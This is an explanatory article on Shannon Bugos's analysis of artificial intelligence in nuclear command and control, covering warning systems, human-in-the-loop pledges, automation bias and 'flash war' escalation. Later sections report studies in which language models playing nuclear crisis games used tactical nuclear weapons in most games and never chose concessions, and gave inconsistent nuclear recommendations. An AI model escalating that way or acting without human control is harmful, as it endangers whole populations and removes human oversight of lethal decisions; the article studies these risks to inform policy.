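# Shannon Bugos on artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control

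## Shannon Bugos's work on AI and nuclear weapons

Shannon Bugos is a nuclear policy analyst who wrote about arms control and new military technology for the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy organisation in Washington. *Arms Control Tomorrow* (2023), her main work on artificial intelligence, examines six military technologies and how each might push a conflict towards nuclear war. She joined a debate about how far nuclear-armed states should let software into the systems that warn of an attack and carry the order to respond. The US government holds that AI may assist so long as a human decides. Bugos worried about the assistance itself, because leaders who are short of time and flooded with data may rely on it so heavily that they make little of the decision themselves.

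The Arms Control Association was founded in 1971 and has published a journal, *Arms Control Today*, since 1974, according to the programme of its *2023 Annual Meeting* (2023). It campaigns as well as doing research, and its stated aims include narrowing the role of US nuclear weapons and reducing their cost. It wants its research to produce proposals that officials can use.

In 2021, Bugos was a research associate at the Arms Control Association and shared bylines on news items about US-Russian talks with Kingston Reif, then the association's director for disarmament and threat reduction policy. By May 2023 she was senior policy analyst. Her staff profile, *Shannon Bugos, Senior Policy Analyst*, lists her subjects as US-Russian arms control, disarmament and risk reduction, the US defence budget, China's arsenal, hypersonic weapons and emerging technologies. AI is not listed separately and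 falls under emerging technologies.

### From the sensor to the launch crew

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the sensors, networks, procedures and people that leaders use to learn of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and pass on orders. Cortino and Murphy, in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026), count more than 250 components in the American system, which has grown piece by piece since the 1950s.

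Early warning consists of satellites, radars and the analysis of what they detect. If an adversary fires a missile at the United States, infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines within minutes of liftoff. Once the missile is coasting, ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom track it. The radars also provide a check on the satellites, because the two work on different physical principles and a fault in one should not appear in the other.

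Officers then have to judge what the signals mean. The reports go to command centres, chiefly the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and Strategic Command's Global Operations Center in Nebraska. Staff there compare the sensor data with classified intelligence, open sources and the assessments of commanders in the field. Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, also gives the president options.

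Only the president can order nuclear use. After an order, a command centre sends an emergency action message to the crews of missile silos, submarines and bombers, who carry out the launch. Two types of aircraft, the E-4B and the E-6B, serve as airborne command posts in case an attack destroys the centres on the ground.

An intercontinental missile can arrive in less than thirty minutes. Detection, assessment, consultation and decision must all fit within that time if the president is to keep the option of launch on warning, which means firing US missiles after an attack is detected and before it lands. The nuclear command and control system must also meet the conflicting demands known as "always/never". A presidential order must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order.

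Computers have been part of this chain since the late 1950s, when an early network called SAGE connected warning systems with the people who controlled air defences. AI could add interpretation. At the sensor end, it could judge whether a patch of heat is a missile or something harmless. In the command centre, it could merge radar tracks, satellite images and intercepted messages into one assessment. For the president, it could draft or rank options. This last use is a form of decision support, meaning software that gathers, sorts or interprets information, or suggests options, for a person who decides. At the far end of the chain, AI could in principle send the launch order itself. Bugos described much the same progression in her report, from collecting and processing information to recommending a choice and "perhaps even" executing it. An adversary could also use AI to attack the chain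 from outside, and Cortino and Murphy give the example of an attack that corrupts orders or sensor data and slows the response.

### Loops and stability

Specialists describe human involvement in such a system in terms of a loop. A human is in the loop when the system cannot take a given action until a person chooses or authorises it, so the launch message would wait for the president's order. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the message would go out unless an officer cancelled it in time. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can intervene, so the message would go out without an order and nobody could cancel it.

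Each of these labels applies to a single action. The president may be in the loop for the launch while a program classifies heat signatures with no one checking its work, and a government could still truthfully say it had a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that the phrase has historically covered people who verify and analyse warning-system reports and deal with technical faults, as well as those who make the launch decision.

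Bugos's report also distinguishes automation from autonomy, drawing on a 2020 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Automation covers machines that follow predefined procedures and cannot cope with uncertainty in their surroundings, such as a robotic arm in a factory. Autonomy is a more complex form of automation, in which a machine carries out a task under explicit or implicit rules without human intervention. Machine learning, where a system learns from data, is one way to build autonomy. Bugos treats AI as an umbrella term that refers to no "particular, verifiable technology", which suggests that arms control inspectors would have trouble with it.

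The report assesses all six technologies by their effect on strategic stability. Bugos defines this as a situation in which nuclear-armed countries see no incentive to strike first (crisis stability) or to build up their strategic forces (arms race stability). It depends largely on second-strike forces, the weapons meant to survive an enemy's first strike and retaliate. If both sides trust theirs to survive, neither gains by striking first. A technology can upset that balance without acting directly on nuclear weapons. For example, an unarmed drone would do so if it helped to find hidden missiles.

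### Her writing from 2021 to 2023

Bugos wrote about nuclear diplomacy and missiles before she turned to AI. In the summer of 2021, she and Reif reported in *U.S., Russia Agree to Strategic Stability Dialogue* (2021) that Presidents Biden and Putin had decided to resume talks on reducing the risk of nuclear war. That autumn, Bugos reported in *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups* (2021) that the two countries had created two working groups, one on the principles of future arms control and one on "Capabilities and Actions With Strategic Effects". She and Reif also wrote a report on hypersonic weapons, which the association published in September 2021.

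In October 2022 the Pentagon released the Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an administration's nuclear weapons policy. Bugos covered it in *Biden’s Nuclear Posture Straddles Obama, Trump Policies* (2022), for the December issue of *Arms Control Today*. Much of the article concerns declaratory policy, which is what a government says publicly about when it might use nuclear weapons. As a candidate, Biden had promised to declare that the sole purpose of US nuclear weapons was to deter a nuclear attack and, if necessary, retaliate. The review described deterring such an attack only as their "fundamental role", and Bugos reported disappointment among arms control experts. She also reported that the administration kept a low-yield submarine warhead from the Trump years, cancelled a nuclear-armed cruise missile for the navy and retired the largest gravity bomb. The article also covers plans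 for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, and the prospects for talks with China.

The story does not mention AI, NC3 or the review's pledge to keep a human in the loop on nuclear use. The phrase "emerging technologies" appears once, in a quoted list of topics for discussion with Beijing. The omission is weak evidence of what Bugos thought of the pledge, since a short news story on such a broad document has to leave things out. But it suggests that in late 2022 a specialist could cover the review in some detail without counting AI among its main points.

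*Arms Control Tomorrow* came out on 18 May 2023. On 2 June, Bugos moderated a panel called "Risk and Regulation of AI in Nuclear Command and Control" at the association's annual meeting. The speakers were Paul Dean of the State Department, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

In July she joined a published conversation, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Nuclear Times* (2023). When the host raised AI, Sébastien Philippe, a researcher at Princeton, answered. Bugos's most relevant comments were about the president's position. She had tried a virtual-reality simulation that puts the user in the president's place during a nuclear alert, and had "never been so discombobulated and overwhelmed". She noted that a lot of the information reaching the president comes from the Pentagon, and that voices of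 caution "get pushed aside". One person's experience of a simulator proves little, but it shows why the way a system presents options matters even when the president can refuse them all.

On 13 November 2023 the Arms Control Association and the European Leadership Network, a think tank, held a joint event in Washington. The association's *The Risks That AI Poses for Nuclear Decision-Making* (2023) lists Bugos and Jane Kinninmont of the network as the two moderators. Alice Saltini presented the network's findings from research sponsored by the State Department. Her *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023), dated the same month, covers the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. Matthew Sharp of the State Department and Tom McKane, a former director general at the British defence ministry, also spoke. All five states accept a human in the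 loop, and one question on the agenda addressed the main weakness of that term by asking whether they mean the same thing by it. Bugos chaired the discussion at both events, and neither programme records her own answer.

### Her colleagues' coverage

People other than Bugos, above all senior fellow Michael Klare, wrote most of what the association published on AI. In its November newsletter, the Arms Control Association (2023) described Klare and Bugos as joint leaders of its project on emerging military technology. Judging by the bylines, they divided the work. The association's *Emerging Technology* page lists four news pieces on AI between June and December 2023. Klare wrote three of them alone, on Biden's executive order on AI, the Pentagon's use of commercial AI and the case for AI-controlled weapons in a war with China. He wrote the fourth, on doubts in Congress about commercial AI,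 with Chris Rostampour. Bugos's two news stories on the page, from May and July, are both about hypersonic weapons.

Klare also started earlier. In 2020 he arranged a consultation with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the US government. He and his colleagues urged it to insist on human control over nuclear decisions and to recommend "automated escalation tripwires", devices that would block an escalatory move until a human approved it. In its May newsletter, the Arms Control Association (2023) credits this effort with influencing the commission's final report and, through it, the 2022 pledge. This is the association's account of its own success, and the consultation's effect is hard to separate from everything else that shaped the review.

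Klare's report *Assessing the Dangers* appeared in February 2023, three months before Bugos's *Arms Control Tomorrow*, which cited it. As the titles suggest, Klare concentrated on the dangers, while Bugos focused on remedies. Xiaodon Liang took up the subject for the association in later years. Outside contributors also wrote on it, including Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) saw a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in a nuclear launch. Kimball, the association's executive director, followed with *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). Bugos's own case about AI and nuclear decisions therefore rests on her 2023 report.

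### The workshops behind *Arms Control Tomorrow*

The report concluded a project that ran from March 2021 to December 2022. It was part of a larger European Leadership Network programme, and the German Federal Foreign Office funded it. Three advisers, Marina Favaro, Herbert Lin and Heather Williams, commented throughout and on the final text. Lin also wrote the definition of cyberoperations that Bugos used.

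Bugos chose six technologies: hypersonic weapons, cyberoperations against nuclear systems, anti-satellite weapons, AI-enabled capabilities, drones, and lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Each had to be in service or likely to enter service within about ten years, and governments and civil society had to be already discussing how to control it.

The association then held five virtual workshops of 12 to 20 people each, drawn from former officials and diplomats, policy experts and technical specialists. Participants spent the first half of each workshop defining the technology and discussing its risks to strategic stability, and the second half discussing measures that might reduce those risks. They then split into small groups. The Chatham House Rule applied, so participants could use what they heard but could not reveal who had said it. The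 project leaders picked out the risks that people raised "repeatedly and with great concern" and sorted them into four themes: a faster pace of conflict, more uncertainty, a smaller human role and arms racing.

This is a sensible way to collect plausible routes to disaster because it brings together technical experts and people with negotiating experience. It can also show which remedies they consider feasible, but not how likely any of the routes is. Bugos does not say how many participants raised a given risk or how many disagreed, and under the Chatham House Rule readers cannot check whose experience a claim is based on. The project also did not test how officers behave when software advises them, or measure how often warning systems make errors. Any evidence of that sort in the report comes from history and other people's studies.

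The base for AI is narrower still. Four of the workshops covered one technology each and the fifth combined drones with autonomous weapons, so AI-enabled capabilities had only one session, with at most 20 people. Bugos acknowledged that the same technologies might strengthen early warning and help inspectors verify agreements, but she chose to focus the workshops on the risks. The project ended in December 2022, only weeks after the public release of ChatGPT. Foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind such chatbots, come up once in the main text, as a topic that American, Russian and Chinese scientists might discuss.

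## How AI could make nuclear war more likely, in Bugos's account

Bugos lists the risks under her four themes without ranking them. Applied to AI, they form one argument. Leaders who are short of time turn to software for help, the software makes its own mistakes, and the people who might have caught them have less and less to do. Each government also fears that its rivals are further ahead, so none wants to slow down.

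### Less time and more data

Bugos's argument starts with the speed of modern weapons. Hypersonic missiles fly low and manoeuvre, which delays detection. The experts at her workshops worried most about short- and medium-range versions in a confrontation between Russia and NATO, because distances in Europe are short. *‘Skynet’ Revisited* (Klare, 2020) put the flight time of some new missiles at as little as five minutes, compared with up to thirty for an intercontinental missile.

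AI-enabled sensors give leaders more information than they can check. Somebody has to confirm that a report is genuine, compare it with others and work out what sort of attack is under way. If there is no time for that, leaders may assume the worst and act "more out of panic than strategic thinking", as Bugos puts it, especially if they believe their second-strike forces are in imminent danger.

An obvious way to cope with the flood of information is to let software analyse it, set out the options and recommend one. Leaders would then depend on AI to handle information that AI had helped to create. This could happen even if they had no special faith in the software, as long as they had no quicker alternative.

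### False alarms and exposed missiles

AI could also leave leaders less certain of what is happening. Bugos warns that software sifting the huge amount of data from constant overhead surveillance may produce more false positives (reports of threats that don't exist).

A worked example, which is an illustration and not Bugos's own, shows why even a very accurate system has this problem. Suppose that a country's sensors pick up 10,000 ambiguous events a year, such as space launches, fires and reflected sunlight. The software raises a false alarm for one event in 10,000 and never misses a real attack. The chance of a real attack in any given year is 1 in 1,000. On average, officers will see one false alarm every year and one real alarm every thousand years:

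Share of alarms that are real = 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 1) ≈ 0.001

The software correctly dismisses 99.99% of harmless events, yet only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. A president who heard the first figure could easily think an alarm meant a 99.99% chance that missiles were coming. Even if engineers cut the rate of false alarms tenfold, only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

An independent check would help much more. Suppose a radar with the same error rate has to confirm each alarm, and its errors are independent of the first system's. Both systems would report the same false attack only once in 10,000 years, and about ten in every eleven confirmed alarms would be real. But much of this benefit could disappear if one AI program interpreted data from both sensors, or if two programs were trained on the same data, because a single flaw could then affect both readings.

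The figures are invented, and the share of alarms that are real would be higher in a crisis, when an attack is more likely. The error rate is also hard to know in advance. Bugos warns that a machine-learning system with unrepresentative training data may fail or misinform the people who use it, and there are hardly any real examples of nuclear war to train on. Klare points out that nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, both times against Japan, and that war games cannot accurately predict how leaders would behave. Developers can measure how often a program mistakes an ordinary space launch for an attack, but they can test its response to a real attack only on simulated data.

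Bugos also expects AI to make it easier to find missiles hidden on trucks and submarines. Shanahan points out that a state that fears its missiles will be found has more reason to strike first in a crisis, and even more reason if its rival has automated part of the launch process. Saltini adds that such a state may adopt launch on warning. A false alarm could then lead it to fire, because it would have to launch before an explosion could confirm the attack. These risks exist even if the surveillance works poorly, as long as the state hiding its missiles believes it works well.

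### A smaller role for people

Bugos fears that people will give up control in steps, starting with data processing, and a shortage of time can justify each step. Klare describes a commentary by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin that applied this reasoning to the whole process. They argued that because an attack could leave too little time for anything else, the United States might need an AI system with predetermined responses that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces". Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, publicly rejected the idea.

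The steps in between are easier to defend, so they may matter more. If a program narrows thirty possible responses to three, the president still makes the final choice, but the program has ruled out the other twenty-seven.

Bugos uses a Soviet false alarm to show what people contribute. In September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack while Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. Bugos writes that Petrov chose not to report the attack to his superiors because he thought the computer was wrong, while Klare writes that he waited and then told them he believed the warning was an error. Bugos adds that if Petrov had accepted the data and passed it on, his superiors would probably have retaliated.

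This case shows that a warning system can report an attack that is not happening and that a person can catch the mistake, but not that people usually would. A different officer might have believed the warning, and nobody knows how the Soviet leadership would have responded to it.

Human doubt has also been the problem. In a well-known case from 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

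Bugos discusses both automation bias and the opposite error, undue distrust, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine has raised no alert. Accuracy does not solve the problem, and may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people showed more automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality. Officers using software like that in the worked example, which is right 9,999 times out of 10,000, would get very little practice in doubting it.

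Bugos borrowed the term "flash war" from a 2019 article by Klare. It describes what could happen if machines on both sides had authority to act. The 2020 article compares it to a stock market "flash crash", in which competing trading algorithms trigger each other. In this scenario, China, Russia and the United States each automate nuclear command and control without telling the others how. One country's software misreads a rival's activity as preparation for an attack, and other computers order the first moves towards retaliation. The rival's software detects those moves and responds in kind. Each side's reaction seems to confirm the other's fears, and the exchange escalates into nuclear war.

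The full version could happen only if governments let software order military moves as well as advise on them. A person who had to approve each move would slow the cycle and might stop it. But if officers on both sides approved whatever their software recommended, much the same thing could happen at human speed. The comparison with finance also leaves out an important difference, since an exchange can suspend trading after a crash but nobody has that power over two countries at war.

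### Racing against an unknown

Bugos's last theme is why governments might continue despite these dangers. She quotes Lindsay Rand, another contributor to *Arms Control Today*, who wrote that a country cannot verify the quality and scope of a rival's AI and so must rely on perception.

Missiles are easier to check than AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Two Soviet missiles looked identical from the outside, but only one was illegal, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Research into the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept.

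A cautious government that cannot check its rivals' AI capabilities will overestimate them and hurry its own systems into service, which gives its rivals reason to do the same. Saltini fears that states in this position will adopt AI before verifying its reliability. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Separating the hype from reality* (2025), Sylvia Mishra, who works on nuclear policy there, warns of a "race to the bottom" because there are no international standards for the safe use of AI in nuclear command systems.

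The secrecy that drives such a race also makes it hard to observe. Mishra says AI is already used in sensors and early-warning components that feed the nuclear command system. Two months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into that system or into its formal decision procedures. The two may just be defining the system differently. Still, if American specialists describe the situation so differently, an adversary's planners are unlikely to have a clear picture of it.

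### The case for AI in early warning

Supporters of AI reply that it could reduce several of these dangers. Saltini explains that it could combine data from many sensors, help operators vet possible missile launches before they inform leaders, and spot launch preparations in satellite images. It might also prevent mistakes from tiredness. If software could dismiss a false alarm in seconds rather than minutes, leaders would have more time to think or might never hear of the alarm. The United States and the Soviet Union partly automated early warning during the Cold War for this reason, though both found they still needed people to check the results.

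Bugos concedes much of this, even for "high-risk, time-critical conflicts", where she also expects leaders to become overloaded. The effect of AI therefore depends largely on what happens to the time it saves. AI makes war less likely if officers use that time to question the warning, but the gain disappears if their superiors come to expect faster answers or the other side speeds up as well. Bugos does not weigh the benefits against the dangers, so her report does not establish that AI makes nuclear war more likely overall.

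Shanahan tries to weigh AI's stabilising effects against its risks. The stabilising effects he lists include better early warning, more consistent tracking of an adversary's forces, improved tools for verifying arms control, and safer and more reliable warheads. He concludes that the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions, or of reducing human involvement in a launch, probably outweigh the benefits. He expects AI to be valuable in other uses, such as weapon safety, at little risk.

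His article also extends Bugos's argument beyond the nuclear command system. An error in a conventional intelligence program could spread to other programs and grow as it does. An analyst might, without saying so, use a chatbot for an assessment that later informs nuclear planning. The president would then have no particular reason to be suspicious of the advice, because nobody would know AI had shaped it.

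### Exercises and experiments

Saltini's study for the European Leadership Network drew on two workshops and on reviews of Chinese, French, Russian and British writing. It found that all five recognised nuclear-weapon states see AI as useful for situational awareness, detecting threats early and supporting decisions. It also concluded that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would be exceptionally risky because they are opaque and unreliable.

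The second workshop included two tabletop exercises, in which experts played through crises believing that an adversary had brought AI into its nuclear command system or was using AI-enhanced tools. Their behaviour supports Bugos only in part. She expects overloaded leaders to rely on AI, but many players responded to the flood of data by returning to traditional systems for both analysis and early warning. Younger players, however, were more inclined to trust AI. Players also tended to accept its advice when it matched what they already believed, so a leader who already wanted to escalate might treat that advice as confirmation. They wanted to understand the AI's reasoning and to have separate warning systems that did not all rely on the same AI data sources. Saltini does not give numbers for these tendencies, so the evidence is only suggestive.

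Kahn and colleagues tested how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, responded to advice. Each cadet had ten seconds or less to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave a recommendation that was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated young people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

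In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. Among only the cases where the advice was wrong, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, the figures were about 8% and 18%. But cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of cases, almost the same as the public's 45.1%. Some of them may have been confident in their first answer. Even so, undue distrust, which Bugos covers in one sentence, was far more common here than automation bias.

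That does not settle the question for nuclear warning. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and a nuclear warning system would surely be described that way too. No lives depended on the answers, and the researchers did not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, with no people involved in the decisions. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games, and none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

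GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most under time pressure. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. This fits Bugos's worry about faster conflict, but only some scenarios had deadlines, so their storylines may explain some of the difference. A rule that occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars.

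Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested a task closer to decision support by asking eight models to recommend a course of action to a named country. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 questions, which each model answered five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

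Differences in study design probably explain much of the gap between this result and Payne's. In a game, a model has many turns in which it could use nuclear weapons, with an opponent pushing back, while a multiple-choice question gives it only one chance. Neither figure should be read as a forecast of what AI would advise in a real crisis.

The inconsistency of the answers is more relevant to Bugos's concern. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions, even though only the order of the options changed. For 24% of the questions, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some runs and something non-nuclear on others. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so officials might be inconsistent too. But an officer who asked the software once would see a single recommendation, with no sign that another run might have produced a different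 one.

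## The official position that AI may assist but a human decides

The officers who run US nuclear command and control start from different problems. Their equipment is old, and they have more data than their staff can read. They want AI to help with the data while the president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Since 2022 the US government has publicly pledged to keep a human in the loop on nuclear use, and most other nuclear-armed states have made similar statements. Whether these pledges address Bugos's concerns depends on which steps need a human, and the wording on this has changed between documents.

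### Strategic Command's case for AI

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, made the case for this position in two talks in late 2024. In the *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* (2024), Cotton told military IT staff that replacing outdated NC3 technology was a top priority. His command could not make full use of its data because it came in incompatible formats, people still entered some of it by hand, and new systems waited a long time for permission to operate. Leaders might therefore have to decide with incomplete or contradictory information. Strategic Command was building "AI-enabled human-led" decision-support tools for complex situations with little time. AI would improve decisions, he said, "but we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us".

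Some people took this as a call to let AI decide on nuclear use. Cotton denied it three weeks later at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to CSIS's transcript, *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), he wanted to use the "terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor". His examples were planning, analysing surveillance and tracking the state of his own forces. If a president told him what to achieve, he would rather return with options in a couple of minutes than a couple of hours. He ruled out anything like WOPR, the computer that controls America's nuclear weapons in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

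Cotton compared ageing nuclear systems to a 1960s car, which still runs but needs hours of work that a modern car does not. Age is a good reason to replace NC3 equipment but a weaker reason to add AI to it. The case for AI rests on the data and the speed. Klare and Liang, writing for the Arms Control Association in November 2024, also wanted a more reliable and secure system, but without extra software functions that could fail in new ways.

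Strategic Command's language about AI has become firmer since then. In March 2025, as Shanahan recounts, Cotton told a Senate subcommittee that the command "will use" AI to speed up decisions and that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. A year later Richard Correll, who now leads the command, told a House subcommittee that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help it interpret "vast data streams". Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, cites this testimony as a sign of growing risk. But the command's mission includes much besides NC3, so the testimony does not show that AI is integral to nuclear command.

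The best-documented use of AI within NC3 is in the early-warning sensors that Mishra mentioned, which use a simpler kind of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) describes the systems that detect and track possible launches as semi-automated. The use of AI in decision support is less clear. Klare and Liang wrote in 2024 that the United States, Russia and China were installing AI decision-support systems in both their nuclear and conventional command networks. Cotton named no AI program inside NC3 in either talk, so outsiders cannot tell how much AI-processed material already reaches the president.

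### The history of the pledge

The pledge put an older practice into writing. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence advised the government to affirm "existing U.S. policy" that only people can authorise nuclear use, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Britain made the earliest national statement listed in the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (last reviewed in July 2026). In its June 2022 defence AI strategy, it promised human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems".

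That August the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. As Shanahan points out, the paper does not mention AI.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), published in October, pledged that the United States would keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to begin or end nuclear use. The surrounding paragraph is about accidental and unauthorised launches and does not mention AI either. The Pentagon lists other protections, such as strict launch procedures, backup sensors and forces that can absorb a first strike. It adds that in the most plausible scenarios "there would be time for full deliberation".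 Officials only later presented the pledge chiefly as a promise about AI.

In February 2023 the State Department tried to extend the idea to other countries. Its draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines, recommended human control in almost the same words as the joint paper. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons. Shanahan and Kimball both note the change but give no reason for it. In November 2024 Klare and Liang still described the nuclear clause as part of the declaration, so even specialists could miss the removal.

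Members of the U.S. Congress tried to put the rule into law. The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, a bill dated 1 May 2023, would have barred federal money for autonomous weapons systems that launched nuclear weapons, or selected targets for them, without "meaningful human control". Its sponsors defined this as control over the choice of targets and the time, place and manner of use. The bill has since lapsed.

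A year later US officials urged China and Russia to match the pledge. Paul Dean of the State Department, who had spoken on Bugos's panel in 2023, called it "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior" (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*). China partly did so in November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

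Congress endorsed its own version of this position in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Under that section, the use of AI should not undermine the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated a slightly shortened version of the pledge in its report to the latest review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

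The Arms Control Association fact sheet collects the statements of six other nuclear-armed states and has no entry for Israel or North Korea:

| Country | Main statements | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI strategy, June 2022; joint paper, August 2022 | The weapons, politically; the steps that inform and execute a decision |
| France | Joint paper, August 2022, cited again in 2026 | The steps that inform and execute a decision |
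| Russia | Report to the 2026 review conference | Nuclear matters in general, where human judgement has "a decisive role" |
| China | Biden-Xi statement, November 2024; white paper, November 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons; "all relevant weapons systems" |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| Pakistan | Blueprint from a 2024 summit in Seoul; comment to the United Nations | The steps that inform and execute a decision; decisions on use |

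The United States, Britain and France endorsed the Seoul blueprint too. Russia has objected to putting the American bill's phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. The major nuclear-armed states are not holding talks on how to apply the shared principle.

A promise that a human will decide reassures a rival only if the rival believes it. Cotton told reporters in August 2024 that Strategic Command had no WOPR, but added that whether Beijing and Moscow understood its plans for AI was another question, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

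### What the wording leaves AI free to do

Some of these texts cover the information a leader receives, while others cover only the leader's choice. Suppose software screens thousands of ambiguous sensor readings, dismisses almost all of them and sends the rest to an officer, and the president then picks from a list of responses that another program has ranked. The Biden-Xi statement would allow all of this, because a person still makes the decision. So would the principle in section 1638, provided that people carry out the order.

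The 2022 pledge is more demanding because the word "informing" extends it to the screening and the ranking, and it requires a human in the loop for every critical step. But the passage doesn't define "critical". Dismissing a reading is plainly critical if it shows a real missile and hardly seems so if it is harmless, but nobody can tell without looking. If officers had to review every dismissal, the software would save them little time, but if they reviewed only the alerts, it could discard the first evidence of an attack before anyone saw it.

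"In the loop" is also an awkward phrase to apply to information. The Pentagon's 2012 definition concerns weapons that need an operator to select specific targets and authorise an attack on them. That fits a launch, which either requires a person's approval or does not, better than it fits a warning report. An officer who compares the software's conclusion with the raw radar track and one who just forwards the conclusion could both count as being in the loop. The joint paper's "control and involvement" is looser still, since even a supervisor who can only cancel an action has some control over it.

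In the 2026 version, the government promises a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions", but drops the 2022 text's reference to all critical actions. This may be shorthand, and the Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation. Read literally, though, the new wording might require only one person somewhere in the process, rather than a person at every critical step as the 2022 text does.

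The 2023 bill would have had the force of law, whereas a president can abandon a pledge. That is one reason Kimball considers "changeable national policies" inadequate. But the bill covered less than the pledge does, because it used the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapons system, one that can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Software that recommends a target and waits for an officer's approval does not meet that definition, so most decision support would have remained legal.

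### The pledge in Bugos's report

*Arms Control Tomorrow* came out seven months after the Nuclear Posture Review but does not mention the pledge. Bugos knew the Posture Review. She covered it in a 2022 news story, and in the report she quotes a passage from the same page as the pledge, about a planned independent review of the safety of US nuclear weapons and NC3. The omission is surprising because she was worried about AI collecting and processing information for leaders, and the pledge's word "informing" applies directly to that stage.

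Bugos notes that the February 2023 declaration, which still had its nuclear clause when she wrote, calls for human control over nuclear use. She considers such guidelines "not fully adequate on their own" but thinks they can build consensus and prepare for firmer measures. She does not say what the nuclear clause lacked or ask what a human would have to do to be in control.

Elsewhere in the report, Bugos explains how one country's unilateral declaration can spread. Her example is the US promise of April 2022 not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, which seven other countries joined within months. The nuclear pledge would have been a natural second example. It has since spread too, but less uniformly, because governments have worded it differently, whereas the anti-satellite promise was a single, specific ban. The declaration's nuclear clause was dropped from the final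 text.

### Decisions that software has already framed

Even if the United States fully kept its promise to leave the decision to a human, software could still shape the choice before it reached the president. Klare and Liang warn that leaders could end up "more trapped by AI advice than empowered to navigate crises". Kimball imagines a president who has little time to act after confirmed signs of an attack and receives a set of countermoves devised by algorithms. He calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient". Shanahan fears that AI will give leaders false confidence in the information they see, and that in a crisis they may have no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

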